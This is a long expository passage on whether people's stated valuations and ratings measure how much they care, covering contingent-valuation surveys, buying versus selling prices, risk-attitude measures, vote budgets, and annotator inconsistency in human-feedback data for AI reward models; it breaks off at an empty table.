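In an early study, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked Toronto residents how much they would pay to clean up polluted lakes. People offered almost as much for the lakes in one region of Ontario as for those in the whole province. Kahneman and Knetsch also studied embedding, a related effect in which people put a lower price on a good when they value it as part of something larger than when they value it alone. Kemp and Maxwell found that people asked directly about protection from oil spills off Alaska would pay $85 for it. Other people first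 priced environmental programmes in general, then divided that sum among narrower and narrower causes, and they gave only 29 cents to the same protection.

Embedding would be a problem for the household system too. If Ana names one price for a quiet house, and Ben names separate prices for a music room, a later curfew and a say over the television, Ben's total may be larger only because he priced his wishes separately.

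### Attitudes and amounts

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who answer these questions are expressing an attitude, or how favourably or unfavourably they feel about something, and that dollars are one of several scales for doing so. A person who reads about the oil ponds may picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The feeling this produces is much the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, and it largely determines the answer. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, similarly concludes that people often judge how important a good is and ignore how much of it is being offered.

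If dollars are just another scale for attitudes, they should rank issues much as other scales do. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum and 37 public issues. Each visitor either said how much they would pay, rated importance, stated political support or predicted the satisfaction of contributing. Average payments put the issues in much the same order as the other three measures did, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.84. These correlations are between averages over many people, so they don't show that one person's answers on different measures would agree.

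People can also compare how serious things are without having a sum of money in mind. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a 1979 experiment in which people said how many times better or worse a death from each of 34 causes was than a standard loss to society. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. For a death from alcohol, the average answers were 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, which put the same death at $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. The two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94 across all 34 causes, so they largely agreed on how the deaths compared, but the dollar values depended on an arbitrary standard, as they do with anchored prices.

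People respond to quantity when they can see that it varies, but the amounts they give don't change as a monetary value should. Kahneman and Ritov asked people how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to a species whose population had fallen. People gave more when the fall was larger, but the increase was about the same for popular species as for unpopular ones. Someone who cares more about each dolphin than about each member of a less popular species should increase their contribution more for dolphins.

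Ratings have a related weakness, because they can change when people have a second problem to compare. Visitors to the same museum rated the moral satisfaction of helping with two problems, damage to coral reefs and a rise in a cancer called multiple myeloma among the elderly. When rated first, before visitors had seen the other problem, the reefs averaged 3.54 and the cancer 2.84. When rated second, the reefs averaged 3.24 and the cancer 4.18. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people judge a reef against other ecological problems and a disease against other diseases until a direct comparison makes them use one standard. Ana's 9 out of 10 could likewise mean that she wants the study a lot compared with other rooms, in which case the system couldn't learn from it how much she wants the study compared with other things.

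If answers express attitudes, the surveys can still help show which issues people care about more, but there is no good reason to treat the total as the value of the birds. People may still care strongly about the birds. Kahneman and colleagues drew only on hypothetical questions about public issues, and they allow that the standard economic account may hold for more consequential decisions. People may instead be paying for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. In that case $80 could be a genuine amount, but it would be the value of that satisfaction rather than of the birds.

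### The case for the surveys

When the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether to allow contingent valuation in claims over oil spills, it sought advice from a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel took the results about birds and lakes seriously, but it rejected the view that such surveys contain no useful information.

Arrow and colleagues objected to asking people for the largest sum they would pay. People rarely have to price a public good, so trivial details can sway their answers, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. They preferred a vote on a programme that would cost each household a stated amount, which gives people no strategic reason to misstate whether they would pay that amount. Researchers can present different amounts to different people and estimate average willingness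 to pay from the votes.

Among its many other conditions, the panel said researchers should draw a random sample, preferably interview people face to face, remind them of their budgets and of undamaged alternatives, and let them decline to vote. Researchers should also check that people understood the programme and believed the description of it. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if the answers varied too little with the size of the damage. It concluded that surveys meeting its conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", meaning that courts would weigh them along with other evidence. Researchers later used a vote of this kind to value the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Their estimate, published in *Science* in 2017, was $17.2 billion.

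Asking people to vote on a stated cost does not solve every problem. Desvousges and colleagues also ran their oil-spill survey with yes-or-no questions, and people were still no more willing to pay for the larger programme. When the stated cost was $1,000, 34 per cent agreed to pay it, but only 3 per cent of those who named their own sum named $1,000 or more. But these people filled in questionnaires at shopping malls, which did not come close to meeting the panel's conditions, so a better survey might have produced better answers.

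The panel expected even good surveys to overstate what people would pay, so it advised researchers to make whichever reasonable choice would give the lower estimate. In one study it reviewed, more people said they would contribute to keeping water in two Montana rivers than did so when researchers asked for cash. Among those willing to give, though, the hypothetical and actual contributions were similar in size.

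It also suggested a way to rely less on the sums people name. Market researchers had found that surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. The government could therefore set values for a few standard spills, perhaps with a jury of experts, and surveys could ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of these. The surveys would then rely on comparisons, which people make consistently, but the experts would still have to decide what the standard spills were worth.

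### How much sensitivity is enough

Some surveys do find that people would pay more for a larger amount of a public good. In *Total Economic Values of Increasing Gray Whale Populations*, people said they would pay for a 50 per cent increase in the number of whales, and more for a 100 per cent increase. They valued the second half of the increase less than the first, as we would expect if each addition matters a little less. But each person priced both increases, which makes the difference in quantity hard to miss. The NOAA panel had rejected this design because it could force people to respond to quantity without making their answers more realistic.

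Richard Carson and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of pollution in Los Angeles harbour by asking different people about different amounts of damage. People would pay more to help two species of bird (the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon) and two of fish (the white croaker and the kelp bass) than to help only the fish. Kahneman and colleagues object that people may have responded to the best-loved species on the list and ignored how many species it included.

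The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed a stricter requirement, the adding-up test. For two goods A and B, it requires that

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is in place),

where WTP is willingness to pay. The test also makes a small adjustment because paying for A leaves less money for B. Suppose a household would pay $30 to clean one lake and, once that lake was clean, $20 to clean another. It should then pay about $50 for both. If it offers only $35 for both, it is sensitive to quantity but fails the test.

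The adding-up test allows the second lake to be worth less than the first, so declining interest in additional lakes can't explain a failure. Without such a test, almost any pattern of answers could be attributed to declining interest. If protecting one wilderness area is worth $1 and protecting all 57 is worth $1.28, the other 56 are worth half a cent each on average. Someone who wants to protect wilderness could have that preference, but it would be strange. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any survey will reliably pass the test, because they attribute insensitivity to quantity to general features of human judgment that better instructions can't remove. The NOAA panel did not say how much responsiveness would be adequate, so two experts could accept its conditions and still disagree about whether a survey had met them.

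### Architects and archaeologists

Gregory and colleagues instead conclude from these failures that people can hold strong values for air or wildlife without having put a price on them before a survey asks. They say surveyors should therefore work "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering what is already there. They recommend a method from multiattribute utility theory, which breaks a complicated decision into separate attributes and combines people's judgments of each.

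Suppose a company has dumped a pollutant in Lake Michigan, and a court wants to know the cost of the damage. The procedure has four steps:

1. **List what matters.** Technical experts describe the damage. The analyst then meets perhaps three to ten groups of three to seven people, such as environmental campaigners and members of a local chamber of commerce, to find out why the damage matters to them. The death of many fish might matter because of the ugly shoreline, the loss of genetic diversity and the loss of fishing jobs. The groups try to agree on a complete list, with something measurable for each item, such as dead fish per acre of beach.
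2. **Score and weight each item.** The groups score the possible levels of each item from 0 to 100, and then judge how much each full range matters compared with the others. The analyst checks their consistency. If the full range on the shoreline scale matters twice as much as the range on the diversity scale, and the diversity range matters four times as much as the fishing range, then the shoreline range should matter eight times as much as the fishing range.
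3. **Add up the scores and convert them to money.** In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If one item has a known price, such as the fishery's lost income, that price fixes the value of every other item.
4. **Vary the judgments.** The analyst changes the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most. If groups reach different totals, the analyst asks whether they would accept small changes that bring them closer together.

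Suppose the spill scores 50 on shoreline damage, 25 on lost diversity and 100 on lost fishing. With the weights above, the total is (8 × 50) + (4 × 25) + (1 × 100) = 600 points. If the fishing loss cost $2 million, the whole spill cost $12 million. If it cost $3 million instead, the total would be $18 million, although nobody's judgment of the shoreline had changed. Gregory and colleagues therefore advise checking the conversion against several items with known prices.

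In this procedure, people judge how valuable the lake is without being asked to pay for it. This matters because some people who care a great deal refuse to pay for damage that someone else caused. In one study of air quality, 35 per cent of people refused to name a sum or answered zero, despite reporting strong values on other scales. The procedure can also leave out considerations that the law treats as irrelevant, such as dislike of the company responsible.

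The tradeoff is that the method doesn't use a large random sample. Fewer than a hundred people do the detailed work, so the result depends heavily on which groups the analyst invites. The method also isn't meant to find a value that existed beforehand. Gregory and colleagues accept that their questions would affect people's values in ways they can't fully predict, but they argue that a complete record would let others inspect how the analyst arrived at the figure. When they wrote, they knew of no one who had used the method to price environmental damage.

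Consistency also cannot show that the final figure is correct, because the analyst asks people to fix inconsistent answers, and a model that adds up the items will tend to pass an adding-up test by design. Ana and Ben could each use the procedure to work out what matters to them about the room, and to see and challenge how the system reached its result. But their scores would still be on separate scales, and if the system converted both to money, the comparison would depend on which item it chose to price for each person.

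## Whether different methods rank people in the same order

On average, Kahneman and Ritov's museum visitors ranked public issues in much the same order whether they named payments or rated importance. Stake weighting compares people rather than issues, so it requires different methods to rank people in the same order. The same people still appear to care most if a method doubles everyone's answer, but a method that raises some people's answers and lowers others' can change whose interest prevails.

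Suppose four neighbours share a garden. Carla and Dev want a vegetable bed, Ewa and Femi want a lawn, and an AI system adds up how much each side cares. It could ask each neighbour for a buying price or a selling price for getting their way. The table shows one set of buying prices and two possible sets of selling prices.

| Person | Buying price | Selling price if selling doubles every answer | Selling price if selling reorders people |
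|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (vegetables) | $40 | $80 | $60 |
| Dev (vegetables) | $30 | $60 | $20 |
| Ewa (lawn) | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| Femi (lawn) | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Winner | Vegetables, $70 to $30 | Vegetables, $140 to $60 | Lawn, $120 to $80 |

Both sets of selling prices average $50, so a researcher who looked only at averages couldn't tell them apart. For the same reason, the differences between valuation formats that Shubatt and Yang found in whole groups don't settle whether the formats rank people in the same order. Doubling everyone's answer is harmless because it keeps the ratio between any two people's answers the same. Adding $30 to everyone's answer would also keep people in the same order, but it would help the larger side if the sides were unequal in size.

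The correlation between buying and selling prices is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A correlation also gives a rough idea of how often two methods will agree about which of two people cares more. If people's answers on both methods follow a bell curve (strictly, a joint normal distribution), the probability of agreement for two people picked at random is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0 gives 50 per cent agreement, the same as tossing a coin. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67 per cent, and even 0.9 gives only 86 per cent.

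### Buying and selling prices

Most experiments on buying and selling prices ask one group to buy and another to sell, so they can't show whether the same people name high prices in both roles. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked the same people for both prices. They surveyed 4,000 US adults between 2015 and 2020, in samples designed to represent the population.

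One of the lottery tickets gave an even chance of about $10 or nothing. As sellers, people owned the ticket and went down a list of prices, choosing at each one whether to keep it or sell. As buyers, they had about $10 and chose at each price whether to buy the ticket or keep all their money. The prices covered the same range in both roles, and everyone valued two different tickets. People played one role near the start of the survey and the other near the end, in random order. The computer picked one or two choices from the whole survey to pay out for real.

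On average, people asked for 90 per cent of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68 per cent when buying. Economists call this common gap the endowment effect. If the gap had been the same for everyone, both methods would have ranked people in the same order. But 58 per cent of people named a higher price when selling, 12 per cent named the same price, and 30 per cent named a higher price when buying.

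People who named high selling prices were no more likely than others to name high buying prices. The correlation between the two prices was −0.08 for each ticket, and −0.11 after a correction for random noise. At −0.11, the two prices would rank a pair of people in the same order about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Yet people answered each kind of question fairly consistently. The correlation between two versions of the same measure ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. Among the 1,465 people who took the survey again six months later, the correlations between their earlier and later answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

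The two prices were more closely correlated among people who did well on a short test of cognitive ability. The correlation was 0.32 in the top 5 per cent of scorers, 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh, and 0.13 in five earlier studies with 790 people. Perhaps people who reason more carefully bring their two prices closer together. Even at 0.32, the two prices would put about four in ten pairs of people in opposite orders. A system tested only on students would also look more accurate than it was for everyone else.

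### Why the two prices might be unrelated

Some other questions in the 2016 survey asked for the sure sum that was as good as a fixed lottery. Others asked how large a prize would make a lottery as good as a fixed alternative, such as a sum of money. People's selling prices were closely related to their answers to the first kind of question, with correlations as large as 0.66, but hardly related to their answers to the second. Their buying prices were related to their answers to the second kind, with correlations as large as 0.45.

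Chapman and colleagues explain this with an idea from earlier research that people treat whatever stays fixed in a list of choices as something they already own. They are in effect deciding what to sell a fixed lottery for, or how much of a fixed sum of money to give up for a lottery. A person's apparent willingness to take risks would then depend on whether the question makes them a seller or a buyer. The large correlations also show that the surveys could detect agreement where it existed.

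The paper describes several possible reasons why people value things differently as buyers and sellers, but doesn't choose between them. In a theory called cautious utility, someone unsure whether a thing is worth $2 or $5 to them won't sell it for less than $5, in case they give up something valuable, and won't pay more than $2, in case they overpay. If the top of people's ranges is unrelated to the bottom, their selling prices will be unrelated to their buying prices.

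In another theory, the person has one definite value but also dislikes a bad deal, judged against a reference price such as the usual shop price. Suppose a ticket is worth $3 to someone who thinks $5 is a fair price for it. They will pay at most $3 but won't sell for less than $5. Their buying price then measures how much they value the ticket, while their selling price measures only what they think is fair. If cautious utility is right instead, the person may have no single value for either price to measure.

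A zero correlation could also hide a real value if the two roles distort it in opposite directions. Suppose a person's value is *v*, and a bias *b* raises their selling price to *v* + *b* and lowers their buying price to *v* − *b*. If *v* and *b* vary independently between people, the covariance of the two prices, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

Var(*v*) − Var(*b*),

where Var means variance. It is zero when people differ as much in their bias as in their values. The average of the two prices would then be exactly *v*, so a system could recover each person's value by asking both questions.

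Loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than an equal gain, is the usual proposed explanation for such a bias. But Chapman and colleagues found that people who were more loss averse in other gambles did not have larger gaps between their prices, apart from weak signs of a link among the highest scorers on the cognitive test. They also point out that the opposing effects would have to cancel almost exactly to produce such a small correlation.

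These results may not apply to a room or a garden. A ticket that pays at most $10 can't be worth much more to one person than to another, so there may be little real variation for the two prices to reflect. People may differ far more in how much they want a room or a garden. But wealthy people can name high prices for these in both roles, which would raise the correlation without showing that the prices measure how much people care.

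### Attitudes to risk

Research on attitudes to risk allows a much broader comparison, because psychologists and economists have measured them in so many ways. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, compared 356 measures using data from about 460,000 people. They sorted the measures into three types:

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same type |
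|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | How many times did you drink alcohol in the last seven days? | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | How often do you pick the riskier lottery? | 0.25 | 0.20 |

*Reliability is the share of the differences between people's answers that is not random noise.*

Measures of different types had an average correlation of about 0.1 or less. At a correlation of 0.1, a self-rating and a behavioural task would rank two people's willingness to take risks in the same order 53 per cent of the time.

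Some of this disagreement is reasonable. How often people drink depends on whether they like alcohol and whether they are addicted to it, as well as how they feel about risk. But such differences can't explain why tasks that all involve lotteries give different results. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle*, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave people six behavioural tasks and found that the amount of risk the same person took differed substantially between tasks, even after allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers.

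Group results do not always show the disagreement. *Within-Subject Intra- and Inter-Method Consistency of Two Experimental Risk Attitude Elicitation Methods* reports that two methods gave consistent results for the group, but individuals' answers were far from consistent.

In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) used data from about 13,000 people who rated themselves from 0 to 10 on six traits, including willingness to take risks, patience and altruism, and also made choices for money designed to reveal the same traits. The ratings and choices were only weakly correlated. People's ratings of their willingness to take risks were more closely related to how much money they gave away in the altruism task than to their choices in the risk task. For all six traits, the ranking of US states based on ratings had no significant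 relation to the ranking based on choices.

The same paper also shows mathematically that a high correlation would not guarantee that two measures are interchangeable. In its example, two measures have a correlation of 0.9, but a third variable correlates at 0.22 with one and −0.22 with the other. If the third variable were income, a system that used the first measure would tend to favour richer people and one that used the second would tend to favour poorer people, although the two measures would usually agree about individuals.

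### Stable answers to the wrong question

When people give much the same answers months apart, the method is measuring something lasting about them, but not necessarily what it was meant to measure. If Ana gives nines freely, she will probably still do so next year, and her ratings will be stable partly because of that habit. Annotators who rate AI outputs consistently from one day to the next may also do so partly because of how they habitually use the scale.

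Researchers therefore also look for convergent validity, the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. If Chapman and colleagues had collected only buying prices or only selling prices, their measure would have seemed reliable, since people gave similar answers for two tickets and, to a lesser extent, six months apart. Collecting both showed that a person's buying price was almost unrelated to their selling price.

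Self-ratings can also be stable because people use scales in habitual ways. In the 2025 comparison, people with lower cognitive ability were much more likely to answer 0, 5 or 10. If some people routinely pick 10 when others with similar feelings pick 8, stake weighting would give those who pick 10 extra influence every time.

Two methods can agree without being valid, because they can share a bias. If Ana exaggerates on every scale, her ratings of how much she wants the study and how important it is to her will agree. Agreement is stronger evidence of validity when the methods are unlikely to err in the same way.

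### Ratings and budgets of votes

Researchers who study political opinion have tried to limit exaggeration by giving people a fixed budget. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, asked 3,551 US adults about ten policies, such as gun control and a higher minimum wage. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods:

- **Ratings.** People said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
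- **Ratings with importance.** People also said how important each issue was to them personally, on a five-point scale, and the researchers multiplied the two answers.
- **A budget of votes.** People had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on, so that *n* votes cost *n*² credits.

Each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, which gives people a reason to spread their votes. If every vote took the same number of credits, someone trying to get the most from their credits might spend them all on the issue they cared about most. When the number rises, the ideal strategy is for people to cast votes on each issue in proportion to how much they care about it.

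Participants then had chances to act on their opinions. They learned that 40 of them would win $100, and could promise part of any prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to another participant after learning which causes that person had supported.

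Ordinary ratings predicted these actions reasonably well. For example, people who strongly favoured or opposed gun control promised more money than people with milder opinions. But votes predicted donations significantly better than ratings. In the later tasks, the difference in behaviour between the two ends of the scale was at least twice as large for votes as for ratings, although these estimates were less precise. Adding the importance question to ratings did not significantly improve predictions of any outcome, and the later tasks could not show whether votes were better than ratings combined with importance.

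Votes seem to work better partly because ratings have a maximum that many people reach. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men doing the same work, so the ratings could barely distinguish those who cared most. With a limited budget of votes, people had to decide whether to use them on equal pay or something else. Those who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women, who stood to benefit directly.

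About 6 per cent of people dropped out of the vote-budget survey, compared with 1 per cent for the other surveys, and some of those who stayed may have found the budget confusing or too tight. The experiment shows which method better separated people who acted from people who did not. Because each person used only one method, it can't show whether votes and ratings put the same people in the same order.

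A budget creates another problem for stake weighting because everyone has the same number of credits. Suppose a person cares about each issue by an amount *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and treats each vote on an issue as worth that amount. If they spend all 100 credits in the best way, the number of votes they cast on issue *k* is

10*u*ₖ / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …).

Someone whose level of concern is 3 for gun control, 4 for the minimum wage and 0 for everything else will cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, using 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Someone whose levels are 30 and 40 will cast the same votes. The tenfold difference between them disappears, much as it does when Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's figures by their standard deviation.

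The votes can still predict who donates, because people care most about different issues. But Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that two people who cast three votes for the same policy may not care about it equally, and that adding or removing an issue could change how many votes people cast on the others. If Ana and Ben had equal budgets to spend on household decisions, the system could infer that the room was Ana's main concern and only one of several for Ben. It could infer that she cared more about the room than he did only if it assumed that they cared equally in total.

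### How much of the disagreement is noise

Random noise makes any two measures look less alike than they are. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, and their errors are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂).

Two measures of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have an observed correlation of only 0.5. Some of the correlations in this research could look weak only because the measures are unreliable.

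Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used this argument in 2008 to defend surveys of political opinion. Answers to single questions had made voters' opinions look unstable, but when they averaged answers to many questions about the same issue, the opinions turned out to be much more stable. If each answer has a reliability of *R*, the average of *k* equivalent answers has a reliability of

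*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

A single behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25 measures a person's attitude to risk poorly, but the average of ten such tasks would have a reliability of 0.77.

In 2019 Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv developed a related correction for experiments. The researcher measures everything twice and uses the agreement between the two answers to estimate how much noise each contains. Gillen and his colleagues suggested that noise might explain the low correlations between measures of attitudes to risk.

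Chapman and colleagues applied this correction to buying and selling prices, and the disagreement remained. The reliabilities in their surveys ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, so by the formula above, the observed correlation of −0.08 implies a true one between about −0.10 and −0.13, which fits their estimate of −0.11. The correction strengthens a correlation without changing its sign, so it can't turn one near zero into a large positive one when the measures are this reliable.

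Noise may explain more of the disagreement between behavioural tasks than of the disagreement between tasks and self-ratings. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 can't be expected to have an observed correlation above 0.25, and the average in the 2025 review was 0.20. The average reliabilities of tasks and self-ratings would allow a correlation of up to 0.39, but the observed average was about 0.1 or less. That implies a true correlation of at most about 0.26, so noise leaves much of their disagreement unexplained. These figures are rough because they combine averages from many different measures.

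Bagaïni and colleagues tested the role of noise in another way, by checking whether pairs of more reliable measures agreed better. Reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs. Agreement depended far more on whether the two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment. This suggests that the rough calculation for behavioural tasks may overstate the role of noise. Crosetto and Filippin (2016) compared four such tasks in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* and also found that measurement error explained some of the differences between results, but not all.

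Comparing self-ratings with paid choices gives a similar result. After correcting both for noise, Chapman and colleagues estimated that at least 65 per cent of each self-rating reflected something other than the trait revealed by the matching choices. In their model, this means the true correlation between the two is no more than 0.35.

Correcting a correlation for noise estimates how well two methods would agree without it, but doesn't show whether Ana's price was too high or Ben's too low. If room prices behave like lottery ticket prices, even averaging many selling prices from each person would not show which of them would pay more.

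## Evidence from people who rate AI outputs

Developers of language models collect people's preferences in far larger numbers than experimenters do. They show annotators two or more responses to a prompt and ask them to choose the best or rate each one. They use these answers, called human feedback, to train a reward model, which scores responses as annotators would. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

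Annotators often report only which response they prefer. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and developers typically treat the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. The size of the gap depends on how noisy those choices are as well as on how much the annotators care, so it does not measure strength of preference alone.

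Some developers ask about strength directly. Annotators for Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, marked the response they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta used these labels to set a margin *m*, and trained the reward model to minimise

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) − *m*).

In one version, *m* was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so the margin makes training push the two scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it made less difference as the amount of data grew.

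### Annotators who contradict themselves

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have none, and that developers should find out whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four types, and the table gives an example of each. In every example, one annotator rated the same response to the same prompt more than once.

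| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference: the person answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
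| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps a half-formed one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences and artifacts. They would train models only on the remaining answers and, with caution, on constructed preferences. The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they had given months or years earlier. But later researchers averaged answers to many questions and showed that changeable answers can hide a stable opinion.

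The evidence comes from two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and they called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within annotators. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms.

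An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9 per cent), at the same similarity threshold. The two counts probably include different kinds of pair. PRISM participants saw up to four models answer the same opening prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 7,978 of these conversations, with an average of 3.7 rated responses each. That makes roughly 40,000 pairs of different responses to one prompt, which is close to the appendix's total. Someone who rates two different responses differently isn't being inconsistent, so the lower figure is the better guide. The 56.4 per cent for the median annotator may have the same problem.

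The PluriHarms figure also overstates how often people contradict themselves. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, people rated a request for pupils' personal details 23 points more harmful on average than a question about how a school records grades, which seems reasonable.

The other three pairs are a better test, because each made the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8 per cent differed by 15 points or less and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. The results for each pair suggest two different kinds of error:

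| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Educational background of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

For the app, many people gave the two wordings very different ratings, but the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Averaging over enough annotators would remove most of that variation. For the reactor, people rated one wording as more harmful on average, and a larger sample would only confirm the difference. One annotator rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. But one prompt asked for a rapid rise in reactivity and the other for maximum power, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

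### The 44 repeated cases

The strictest test in PRISM used only cases in which a person had rated the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, twice. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 met this condition. The ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into the four types shown above and classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences.

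Those percentages describe only contradictory answers, because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The researchers also used their own judgment to sort the cases, considering the kind of content, the quality of the response, how the scores differed, whether several standards could apply, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks. They take this division as a sign that the types are meaningful, but it partly follows from their method, because they had used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible.

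Other explanations fit the same ratings. PRISM participants rated several responses side by side, so a polite greeting might get 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three equally good ones. That would be a reasonable way to use the scale, but it would make the ratings useless for comparing how much people care. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings.

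Even annotators who each give the same ratings every time may be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, for example, while another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated ratings can't detect this, and recommend interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

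Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6 per cent of prompts, excluding the less consistent PluriHarms annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. If so, what a model classifies as harmful could depend heavily on whose answers its developers rely on.

They identified these annotators without repeat ratings, by grouping the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measuring how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Most annotators' average ratios were below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

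Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. To see how this affected verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated votes by five annotators at a time, with a cut-off of 50 points for harmful. Compared with votes by everyone, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did.

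The ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency because a theme can contain both mild and dangerous prompts, and someone who carefully distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all alike. The 11 changed verdicts also suggest that some close votes would change no matter which half of the annotators was kept. The less consistent half was more permissive, so a developer who removed it would also make the model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

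Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simplest rival explanation for all these results, that some annotators were not paying attention. They report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the prompt. Age, education, politics and other characteristics predicted almost none of the variation in people's ratios, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

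More elaborate statistical models could account for the noise, but they can't recover a preference from someone who had none, and they need repeated answers to distinguish that person from someone with a weak preference. Repeating some items need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data companies use, or how much they affect the finished AI models.

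### "Slightly better" and "much better"

If labels for preference strength are meaningful, people should stick to strong preferences more often than to weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written both responses, one with access to personal information about the participant and one without. Participants could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

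| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
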